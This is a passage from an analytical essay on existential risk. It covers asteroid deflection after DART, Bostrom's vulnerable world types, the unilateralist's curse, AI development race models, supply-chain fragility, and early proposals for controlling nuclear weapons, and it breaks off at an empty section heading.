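Early warning matters because a small push takes time to move an asteroid far. Ignoring the details of orbits, a change of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid about 3,000 kilometres in ten years but only about 26 kilometres in a month. For comparison, the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. With decades of warning, a spacecraft could hover near a small asteroid and use the spacecraft's gravity to pull it aside. If the push had to be stronger or come later, a spacecraft could crash into the asteroid. The largest objects would need the nuclear explosions described in the first section.

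Sagan and Ostro mentioned collision as a method of deflecting asteroids in 1994, but set it and several others aside because they were either too weak or unlikely to be available soon. On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos, at more than 22,000 kilometres per hour. Neither asteroid threatens the Earth. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes.

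The change was much larger than scientists had predicted. Rock thrown off by a collision gives the asteroid an extra push in the opposite direction, but the size of that push depends on what the asteroid is made of. The European Space Agency sent its Hera spacecraft to find out, and the team presented its first results on 25 November 2026. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), a crater now spans the full width of the side that DART struck. Dimorphos is tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide surround the pair.

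Researchers need the mass of Dimorphos to calculate how much momentum the collision transferred, and Hera has yet to measure it. The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026) says Hera will approach to within 13 kilometres in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the inside of the asteroids. Michael Kueppers, the mission scientist, told Reuters that this kind of knowledge is needed to apply the method to another asteroid.

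DART is the best evidence that people can change an asteroid's course, but the asteroid it hit, Dimorphos, is small. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across, the size at which Sagan and Ostro expected a global catastrophe, would have about 1,000 times the mass of Dimorphos if it had the same density. So the same collision would change its speed by only about a thousandth as much.

An attempt to deflect an asteroid could also fail for political reasons. In *The Precipice*, Ord expected humanity to unite against a visible threat such as an approaching asteroid. After the Covid pandemic, Ord concluded that such unity lasts only a few months before people return to their old divisions. A deflection, however, might take several governments years of work.

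### Dangers that technology has not removed

Long-period comets, which come from the outer solar system, could arrive before anyone was ready. Sagan and Ostro expected only a few months of warning, and a comet's gas and dust would hide its solid core and make its path harder to predict. Comets cross the Earth's orbit far less often than asteroids, but they move faster and can release up to ten times as much energy as an asteroid of similar size. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for up to a quarter of the serious impact hazard. They thought civilisation probably could not afford a defence against comets at the time, though detectors far from the Sun might one day give earlier notice.

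Nobody has a proven way to stop a supervolcanic eruption. Monitoring might give local people time to leave, but it would not prevent ash and sulphur from dimming the Sun over much of the world. Technology can help more with the aftermath, for example through food stores or crops that grow in cold, dim conditions. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone, across very different environments, to cause extinction, but adds that some potential catastrophes are still too large for humans to avoid or defend against.

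If Ord's estimates are about right, technology has made the most progress against a small part of natural risk and much less against the largest part. In the illustrative formula from the first section, m (the share of natural risk that technology prevents) is still well below 1.

### How good coordination would have to be

Suppose, generously, that a new technology removed all natural risk, and that this risk was as high as one in 870,000 a year. Suppose the technology also created an anthropogenic risk that would be one in 10,000 a year if nobody coordinated to prevent it. The yearly total falls only if

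(1 − c) × 1/10,000 < 1/870,000,

where c is the share of the new risk that coordination prevents. This requires c to be above about 98.9 per cent. If coordination prevented 95 per cent, the remaining danger would be one in 200,000 a year, more than four times the natural risk that the technology had removed.

The answer depends heavily on how much natural risk there was to remove. In the following table, the new danger stays at one in 10,000 a year.

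| Natural risk removed, per year | Share of the new danger that coordination must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 88.5% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.99% |

The first three rows use the limits from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Even mediocre coordination would be enough at the first row's rate of one in 14,000, but they chose that rate as a ceiling that is almost impossible to exceed, and they think the true rate is probably far lower. The last row is Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, converted to a yearly figure. It shows how little new danger a perfect asteroid defence could justify by itself.

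One in 10,000 is an invented figure, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that it is not unreasonably high. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war during the crisis was at least a third and perhaps a half. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, Kennedy's odds would imply an extinction risk that year more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. It would be more than 250 times the limit of one in 870,000. Kennedy's odds were a personal impression of an unusually dangerous year, and the one in a thousand is an assumption. Still, both would have to be far too high for the nuclear risk in 1962 to fall below the natural risk.

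### The reply from a million years

A defender of technology can object that a single year is too short a period to consider, because natural risk continues indefinitely and humanity could not reduce it without technology. If the risk of extinction is one in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 32 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten million is about one in 100,000. Even if humanity survived every asteroid and eruption, the Sun would eventually become too bright for life on Earth.

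On this view, a large risk may be worth taking once. If developing advanced technology carried a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, the same as Ord's human-caused total for the century, and humanity was permanently safe from both nature and itself afterwards, its chance of surviving the million years would be about 83 per cent. The chance for a humanity that stayed with stone tools would be 32 per cent. This is the strongest case for technology that natural risks can provide, and it holds even though the natural risk in any one year is tiny.

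This argument, however, assumes that the natural extinction rate is close to its upper limit and that the human-caused danger will end. If the natural rate were one in ten million a year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years even without technology. And humanity would be very unlikely to survive even 100,000 years if the human-caused risk stayed at one in 10,000 a year despite whatever coordination could achieve.

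The million-year argument supports having protective technology eventually, but it gives little reason to hurry. At a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, waiting another thousand years for telescopes and rockets would mean accepting about a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. Humanity could improve its chances of survival by much more than that if it used the time to become better at coordination. It is a separate question whether delay would also reduce the dangers that people have already created.

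### The deflection dilemma

The calculation so far leaves out any risk from asteroid defence itself. Sagan and Ostro warned (see the first section) that the same skill could send a harmless asteroid into the Earth. They thought this would take more effort than a deflection, but not many times more. Nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons, a little more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070.

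Better surveys would make it easier to find an asteroid that someone could steer into the Earth. Of the 100 or so large asteroids known in 1994, only about one per century would pass close enough. Sagan and Ostro thought a nearly complete catalogue, which they then expected to contain about 2,000 large asteroids, might reduce the wait for a suitable one to a few years.

The chance of a natural impact that would disrupt civilisation was one in a few thousand per century. The chance of misuse was unknown, but they thought it "probably much higher". They noted that Hitler had ordered the destruction of what Germans themselves needed to survive, and they also worried about terrorists and careless technicians. A survey would probably find a threatening asteroid decades or centuries before it arrived, so they saw almost nothing to lose by waiting until one was found to build a defence.

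Founders Pledge disputes that misuse is likely. A defender only has to make an asteroid miss Earth, in almost any direction, while an attacker has to steer it into one small moving target. The weapon would be slow and hard to hide, and a defender with similar technology could push the asteroid away again. The impact might also destroy the attacker's own country. A state able to do this would already have quicker and more precise weapons, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find a contagious biological weapon much cheaper.

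Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* argues that asteroid defence will not need nuclear weapons. A fleet of small spacecraft built to collide with asteroids would be much less useful to an attacker than nuclear weapons. But it would not protect against the largest asteroids, for which the National Research Council found nuclear explosives to be the only practical defence.

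These answers make a deliberate attack look unlikely, though defenders could push an asteroid away again only if someone had already built the defence that Sagan and Ostro wanted to postpone. They do not show that misuse is less likely than a natural impact, which itself looks very unlikely now that astronomers have found most of the large asteroids. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that a self-inflicted impact was extremely unlikely but might still be the greater of the two risks. Founders Pledge itself expects the danger to grow if people settle other planets, since a hostile settlement on Mars might have less to fear from ruining the Earth.

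Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait now looks too strong for a different reason. DART moved its target much further than expected, and Hera has found damage that surprised the scientists. If the first attempt had been on a dangerous asteroid, it could have gone wrong in ways nobody had foreseen. Governments can run tests like these on harmless asteroids without keeping a fleet of nuclear interceptors ready to launch. The tests make a later defence more reliable and give a would-be attacker little help with aiming an asteroid at Earth.

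### Knowledge as the general defence

The physicist David Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker both think that counting threats one at a time misses the main benefit of technology. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. He concludes that problems are inevitable but solvable, and that every evil results from a lack of knowledge. Nobody can foresee all future dangers, so a society that only tries to prevent the ones it foresees will be helpless against the others. Its best protection is a general ability to solve problems quickly, which grows with science and wealth.

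Pinker makes a related case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Most species die out from natural causes, and he regards technology as humanity's best hope of postponing the same fate. He thinks people who imagine disasters in the distant future should also imagine distant remedies, such as growing food under fusion-powered lights. He is less worried than Flint about misuse. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that it takes more people to turn a more powerful technology into a weapon, and that society can restrain a large group more easily than a lone attacker.

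Some defences are as general as Deutsch and Pinker describe. A food supply that did not need sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war, even if nobody had predicted which would happen. When the break-even calculation includes only natural risk, it understates what technology can offer, because it leaves out protection against human-caused disasters such as nuclear war.

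The main criticism of Deutsch's principle is that people may not solve a soluble problem in time. People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom pointed out in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. The principle would still hold if a civilisation destroyed itself for lack of knowledge. It gives no probability that humanity will find the knowledge it needs in time, and Deutsch does not claim that success is guaranteed.

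Natural hazards are an unusually favourable case for his view because they do not respond to what people learn. An asteroid stays on its path while astronomers take 30 years to find it and engineers practise deflecting another one. A hostile state or a terrorist can read the same research as the defenders and change plans to evade them.

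## Finding how a technology becomes dangerous when coordination is poor

Unlike asteroids, inventions change what people can do to one another and what they gain by doing it. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes four ways a new technology could devastate a civilisation as loosely governed as ours. Three depend on poor coordination, while the other could destroy even a civilisation that coordinates perfectly. Simple models can explain how, in each of those three, a group produces an outcome that almost none of its members want.

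### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, the image that Ladish borrowed. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black one. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

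Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. His full definition of that condition, which the first section gave only in outline, has three parts:

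1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited global governance. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems or protecting global commons, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
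3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

By devastation he means a disaster that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity, cuts world output by more than half for over a decade, or does comparable harm. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. The Great Depression, by comparison with the second threshold, cut world output by about 15 per cent at most, and the world economy soon regained most of the loss.

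Both thresholds are lower than existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose them because he wanted to know what would justify drastic remedies such as intensive surveillance, which people might accept to prevent something much less severe than extinction. Someone could therefore accept his hypothesis and still think existential risk is low. The choice also affects the comparison with nature, because Bostrom thinks technological dangers plausibly exceed natural ones but finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

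He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Unlike Ladish, he does not predict extinction. People can remove a vulnerability by inventing an affordable protection, and better policing or governance could prevent a catastrophe while the vulnerability lasts.

### When anyone can cause mass destruction

Bostrom's best-known example, "easy nukes", begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear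 physics, some of the scientists it shut out would have worked out why. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have destroyed many cities first.

This is a *Type-1* vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks someone would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

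He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Yet he estimates that halving the residual would reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many users it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, then halving the residual helps only when that number is between half the residual's present size and its full size. That interval is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10 per cent of the narrower range and 5 per cent of the wider one.

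Someone who means well may set off such a disaster by revealing the method that makes it possible. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) studies groups whose members all want the common good but may judge a risky step differently. If each member can take the step alone and acts on their own judgement, the group will take it more often than it should.

Suppose ten laboratories each hold the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. With 100 laboratories it is more than 99 per cent, even though each laboratory is no more likely to publish than before. The laboratories that keep quiet cannot make up for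 one that publishes, because nobody can make a published result secret again.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth tends to win, and may well have paid too much. In the same way, the laboratory that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

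The 40 per cent figure assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed safety review, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one publishes would be between 5 and 40 per cent.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to every agent. A laboratory that knows nine others face the same choice can demand stronger evidence before it publishes. To keep the group's chance of error at 5 per cent, each of ten laboratories would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.5 per cent, and each of 100 to about 0.05 per cent. But raising the standard of evidence works only if nearly all the laboratories know about the others and adjust.

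Another remedy is for each member to give weight to the group's judgement. The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), argues for such a norm. But the paper concedes that history does not clearly support its principle, as *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out. Lone actors sometimes have reasons that the majority has missed. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from challenge. One magazine was enough to override the government's judgement, though its readers still had no fissile material to build a bomb.

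The unilateralist's curse applies to people who share a goal. It therefore explains how a dangerous secret gets out better than it explains why someone uses it, because the apocalyptic residual does not share that goal. But the arithmetic is the same in both cases. If many people each have some independent chance of acting alone, someone almost certainly will.

### When powerful states gain by going first

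Bostrom's "safe first strike" example is a Cold War in which the side that struck first would have survived relatively unharmed, or might at least have expected to. It involves no fanatics or cheap bombs. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the real Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower could strike back with weapons that survived an attack. Missile submarines were especially important because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that a nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect a missile launch in time.

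Suppose a country loses nothing if there is peace and 100 units if its enemy strikes first. If the country would lose 90 units by striking first, because the enemy can retaliate, a government that wants to minimise its expected loss will strike only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 90 per cent. If the country would lose only 10 units, the government will strike once it thinks that chance is above 10 per cent. Its rival makes the same calculation, so each has more reason to fear the other, and both may end up in a war that neither wanted.

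Bostrom calls this a *Type-2a* vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. His example has some basis in fact. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a time during the Cold War, American forces could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. Bostrom also cites research suggesting that better sensors, data processing and drones now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

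A technology can also become dangerous when developers race to build it first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between several teams to build the first AI. They assume that the first AI will be very powerful, so each team wants to win and will skimp on safety precautions if it has to. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

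A simple race of this kind has two teams. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on its rival's safe success falls from 1 when it has no *enmity* to 0 when its enmity is complete, at which point losing is as bad as a disaster.

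Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.8 and its rival a skill of 0.5, and both know this. With complete enmity, the rival would give up all its precautions to win, which would give it a score of 0.5. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its own safety at 0.3 or below, so the chance of disaster is at least 70 per cent. If enmity is half as strong, the leader can stay ahead with a safety of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and it would value that gamble no more highly than the leader's 60 per cent chance of success. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

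Extra teams increase the danger because they tend to shrink the leader's margin over the next team. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that margin averages one third with two teams and one eleventh with ten. With complete enmity, going from two teams to ten raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 91 per cent.

*Racing to the precipice* likewise finds that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. If skill counted three times as much in the example, the leader's margin would be 0.9, and the chance of disaster would be only 10 per cent even with complete enmity.

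The danger also increases when the teams know more about each other. Suppose two teams with complete enmity know nobody's skill, not even their own. Each would choose a safety of 0.5, because any further cut would reduce the value of winning by more than it improved the chance of winning. The chance of disaster would be 50 per cent, compared with an average of 67 per cent when both teams know all the skills. The risk is higher in the second case because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions as far as it must to stay ahead.

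This result challenges the expectation that openness between rivals makes them safer. However, knowing how close a rival is differs from being able to check that it is keeping an agreement, and the teams in this example have no agreement to check.

### When many small harms add up

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" example, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the Earth warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also be more plentiful and clean energy more expensive. No driver, factory or country could cause the disaster alone, but each gains from activities that emit greenhouse gases. Bostrom calls this a *Type-2b* vulnerability.

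Cutting emissions is a global public good, so countries do too little of it. If a country receives 5 per cent of the benefit and its government considers only its own citizens, it will pay only for measures that cost less than 5 per cent of the total benefit. Suppose a measure would cost $20 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage worldwide. The country's share of the benefit is $5 billion, so it would refuse to pay for the measure alone, even though the worldwide benefit is five times the cost. Twenty such countries could each pay $1 billion and receive $5 billion, but each would do better still if the other nineteen paid for everything.

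Individuals have even less reason to hold back. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. It would take about four billion people to cause the disaster, so one person's restraint would almost certainly change nothing. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2 per cent, the added altruism would prevent disaster only if the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent. Bostrom grants that people may make larger sacrifices to avoid contributing to a harm than they make to do good.

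The incentive to spend too little applies to protection in general. Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that many aspects of safety are roughly public goods, so markets supply too little of them. A company pays the full cost of making its laboratory safer, even though most of the people it protects contribute nothing.

### When even good coordination fails

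In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might heat the surrounding air or water enough to start a self-sustaining fusion reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. Nine years later, American scientists badly miscalculated the power of the Castle Bravo bomb. They expected it to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, or 8 million at most, but it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

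If the mistake had been in the earlier calculation, life on Earth might have ended in 1945. Bostrom hesitates to call such an outcome a pure accident. If the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. The race to build the bomb would then have been a cause, along with bad luck.

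He therefore reserves the term *Type-0* for a technology that people would choose to use even if they coordinated well, because they wrongly believed it would do more good than harm. In his example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment begins converting ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden flaw. Suppose the calculated risk of disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

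Accidents of this kind limit the claim that anthropogenic risk is a product of power and poor coordination. In the illustrative formula from the first section, anthropogenic risk is d(1 − c), which is zero when coordination is perfect. A fuller version needs another term:

yearly risk = n(1 − m) + d(1 − c) + a

Here *a* is the risk per year from accidents that well-coordinated people would fail to foresee. Better coordination can reduce it indirectly, since people who are not racing can take ten years to check a calculation. But coordination can also spread a mistake if a single authority decides for everyone, and Bostrom notes that leaders with strong surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions. If *a* is large, invention would be unsafe even if all the world's governments agreed. Nobody knows how large it is, because hidden dangers have no warning signs.

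### Whether the urn contains a black ball

Humanity's safe record with inventions is weaker evidence of future safety than it looks. Suppose people have made 10,000 inventions that might have been black balls, and none of them was. If each had the same independent chance of three in 10,000 of being black, there would still be about a 5 per cent probability of such a clean record. At that rate, the next 10,000 inventions would be about 95 per cent likely to include a black ball. Someone who initially considered every possible rate equally likely would, after seeing the clean record, put the probability of a black ball in the next 10,000 at about a half.

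This calculation is not evidence for a black ball either. Someone with good reasons from physics or biology to think that very destructive technologies are hard to build would start from a lower rate and get a lower probability. But assuming a constant rate may make the probability too low, since modern inventions give people far more power than stone axes did.

Nielsen proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's view. Under his *Friendly World Hypothesis*, people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range and points out that neither is testable in the usual sense. Inventing a cheap technology that wiped everyone out would count against the friendly hypothesis, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. It is also impossible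 to examine every possible technology.

Nielsen gives several reasons to distrust the feeling that a simple and enormously destructive invention is absurd. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that the energy of a nuclear explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so nuclear weapons are expensive for other reasons, such as the difficulty of producing fissile material.

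Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could easily start a magnesium fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the example may not be physically accurate, but it shows how a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it.

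Nielsen partly accepts the objection that if such a simple disaster were possible, it would have happened naturally at some point in the Earth's billions of years. But random events produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand the science can look directly for the dangerous ones.

He also corrects his own earlier view that whether such inventions exist depends only on the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can fight it. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building rules. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one world and a grey ball in another.

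### Whether one technology can neutralise another

Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom's paper, thinks there is usually more than one possible defense against a dangerous technology. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or improvements to the human immune system could all work against engineered viruses. People might survive even easily made nuclear weapons if they had explosion-resistant buildings or lived much further apart.

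Tabarrok's simplest urn contains one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have a 50 per cent chance of drawing the black one first. If they draw both together, he counts them as safe. He concludes that more inventors working at once can reduce risk, provided every black ball has an antidote.

One objection is that a defence takes time to put in place after it is discovered. Suppose scientists discover a dangerous virus and its vaccine on the same day. If an attacker needs one year to use the virus and governments need five years to vaccinate everyone, the world is exposed for four years. The defence may also have to work everywhere, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

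Tabarrok answers that relative cost is what matters. In his example, a virus that costs $5 per infection might need a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. He counts something as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough to work when it arrives at the same time as the threat. His conclusion follows from this definition, but whether such antidotes exist remains to be shown. His price comparison is also too favourable to the defender. At $1 a dose, vaccinating eight billion people would cost $8 billion, while the maker of a contagious virus would pay only for the first few infections.

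Bostrom's framework allows for antidotes, since a vulnerability ends once people can feasibly prevent unacceptable damage. He and Tabarrok disagree about how often that will happen. Bostrom thinks destruction may keep its advantage over defence in some fields even when technology is as advanced as it can be, which would leave the world vulnerable.

Antidotes work better against some types of danger than others. Cheap clean energy would be a good antidote to global warming, because people would no longer gain by burning fossil fuels. Between rival states, however, a protective measure can look like a threat. A country can protect its ability to retaliate by building many missiles in hardened silos. But Bostrom notes that a large enough arsenal could also destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike, which would make any crisis more dangerous.

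### Fragility without a black ball

David Manheim thinks people could bring about collapse without ever drawing a black ball. His paper *The Fragile World Hypothesis* suggests that as useful technologies accumulate, they become so dependent on one another that a shock large enough to destroy the whole system becomes almost certain.

If a system stops whenever any of its parts fails, and the parts fail independently, its chance of failure is

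1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ),

where each F is the chance that one part fails. A system with 100 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, has about a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. An independent backup for every part would reduce this to about 1 per cent. But if each part and its backup both relied on the same supplier, one failure there could stop everything.

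Manheim uses farming as an example. A family farm once depended mainly on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, so a single fault can affect many farms at once. People also become unable to return to older methods as they discard equipment and experienced workers leave.

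Companies may not know how much they depend on one another. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. Research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back.

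Poor coordination also adds to this danger, because resilience is a public good. A company that fails completely loses only its own business, even if its failure ruins others, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for everyone. Manheim adds that moderate spending can make the eventual failure bigger, because people keep building larger and more tightly connected systems when failures are rare.

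Manheim's argument holds only if at least one critical system keeps becoming more efficient at the expense of resilience, growth does not create so much surplus that backups become easy to afford, and some weaknesses stay hard to find. For failures to cause a wider collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler systems, and failures must spread or happen together. Manheim accepts that good design can prevent fragility, as it has in computer networks.

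The supply-chain examples support the claim that hidden dependence is common. They are much weaker evidence for a complete collapse, because a shortage of car paint is far less serious than a shortage of food, and people work hard to restore essential services when they fail. A collapse would also have to be permanent to be existential. More plausibly, fragility would make other disasters worse, for example if an eruption or a war cut off the supplies that modern farms depend on. Stricter policing or kinder motives would do little to help, because the harm can happen without anyone intending it.

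### Placing a new technology

Four questions are enough to place most new technologies among Bostrom's types:

1. Who can use it? If individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction with it, the danger resembles easy nukes. Estimate how many people could act alone, because even a small chance of misuse or misjudgement by each can make disaster likely.
2. Who bears the harm? If many users each gain while most of the damage falls on others, the danger resembles worse global warming. Compare what each user saves with that user's own share of the damage.
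3. Who gains by going first? If a state or company would lose badly by waiting, the danger resembles a safe first strike or a race. Consider how many rivals there are, how close they are and how much each fears the others' success.
4. Can anyone know the danger beforehand? If careful study might miss it, the danger resembles surprising strangelets. Agreement between rivals would then help mainly by giving them time to investigate.

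A technology can fit more than one type, and its type can change as it spreads. One example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Bostrom thinks researchers should leave it alone because he worries about any method that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller plant. At first, only states and large companies could use such a method, and a state that feared a rival's bomb would have a reason to develop it quickly. The users might gain slightly cheaper nuclear power, while many other people would face a greater risk of nuclear attack. Physicists can foresee this danger, so it is not a hidden accident. It would begin as a problem between rival states and become more like the easy nukes type as the equipment became cheaper.

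## Judging how well humanity coordinates

Models of races and public goods show how coordination can fail, but not how often it does. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record for checking this. People recognised the danger at once, and in 1945 some said what they thought humanity would have to do to survive.

### The forecasts of 1945 and 1946

In a House of Lords (1945) debate on 28 November, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that atomic bombs would soon become much cheaper and much more destructive. He thought a later weapon might use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen and set off a far larger explosion, as the hydrogen bomb eventually did. He argued that nations had to abolish great wars altogether, not just make them rare, or civilisation would end and leave only a few people in remote places who lacked the science to build bombs.

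Russell did not trust a simple ban on atomic bombs, because nobody could enforce it. A country seriously considering war would lose more by obeying the ban than by breaking it. He also saw little use in handing the bombs to the United Nations, which was too weak to fight a great power. Nations would first have to want international control, and then create a body strong enough to be the only holder of atomic energy. He thought there would probably be no great war for ten years, which left some time to win the Soviet Union's cooperation.

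The physicist Niels Bohr had come to a similar view during the war. In an interview reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Niels Bohr and nuclear weapons*, the physicist Freeman Dyson credits him with originating the idea of international control and says he took it to both Churchill and Roosevelt. In his foreword to *One World or None* (1946, edited by Masters and Way), a report to the public on the atomic bomb, Bohr argued that control would work only if countries shared their scientific information and let international inspectors see any dangerous work. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) repeated his wartime case for preventing a secret arms competition.

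Other speakers in the Lords hoped for less. Viscount Maugham agreed that abolishing war was the only complete answer, but feared that a catastrophe would come first. He wanted trustees, either members of the United Nations or the United States alone, to hold a store of bombs and retaliate against any aggressor. The speaker before Russell had heard that Texas was once the most courteous state in America, because every man in the saloon carried a gun and shot well. He said nations with atomic bombs might become polite for the same reason, but thought this too big a risk to take.

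### What happened instead

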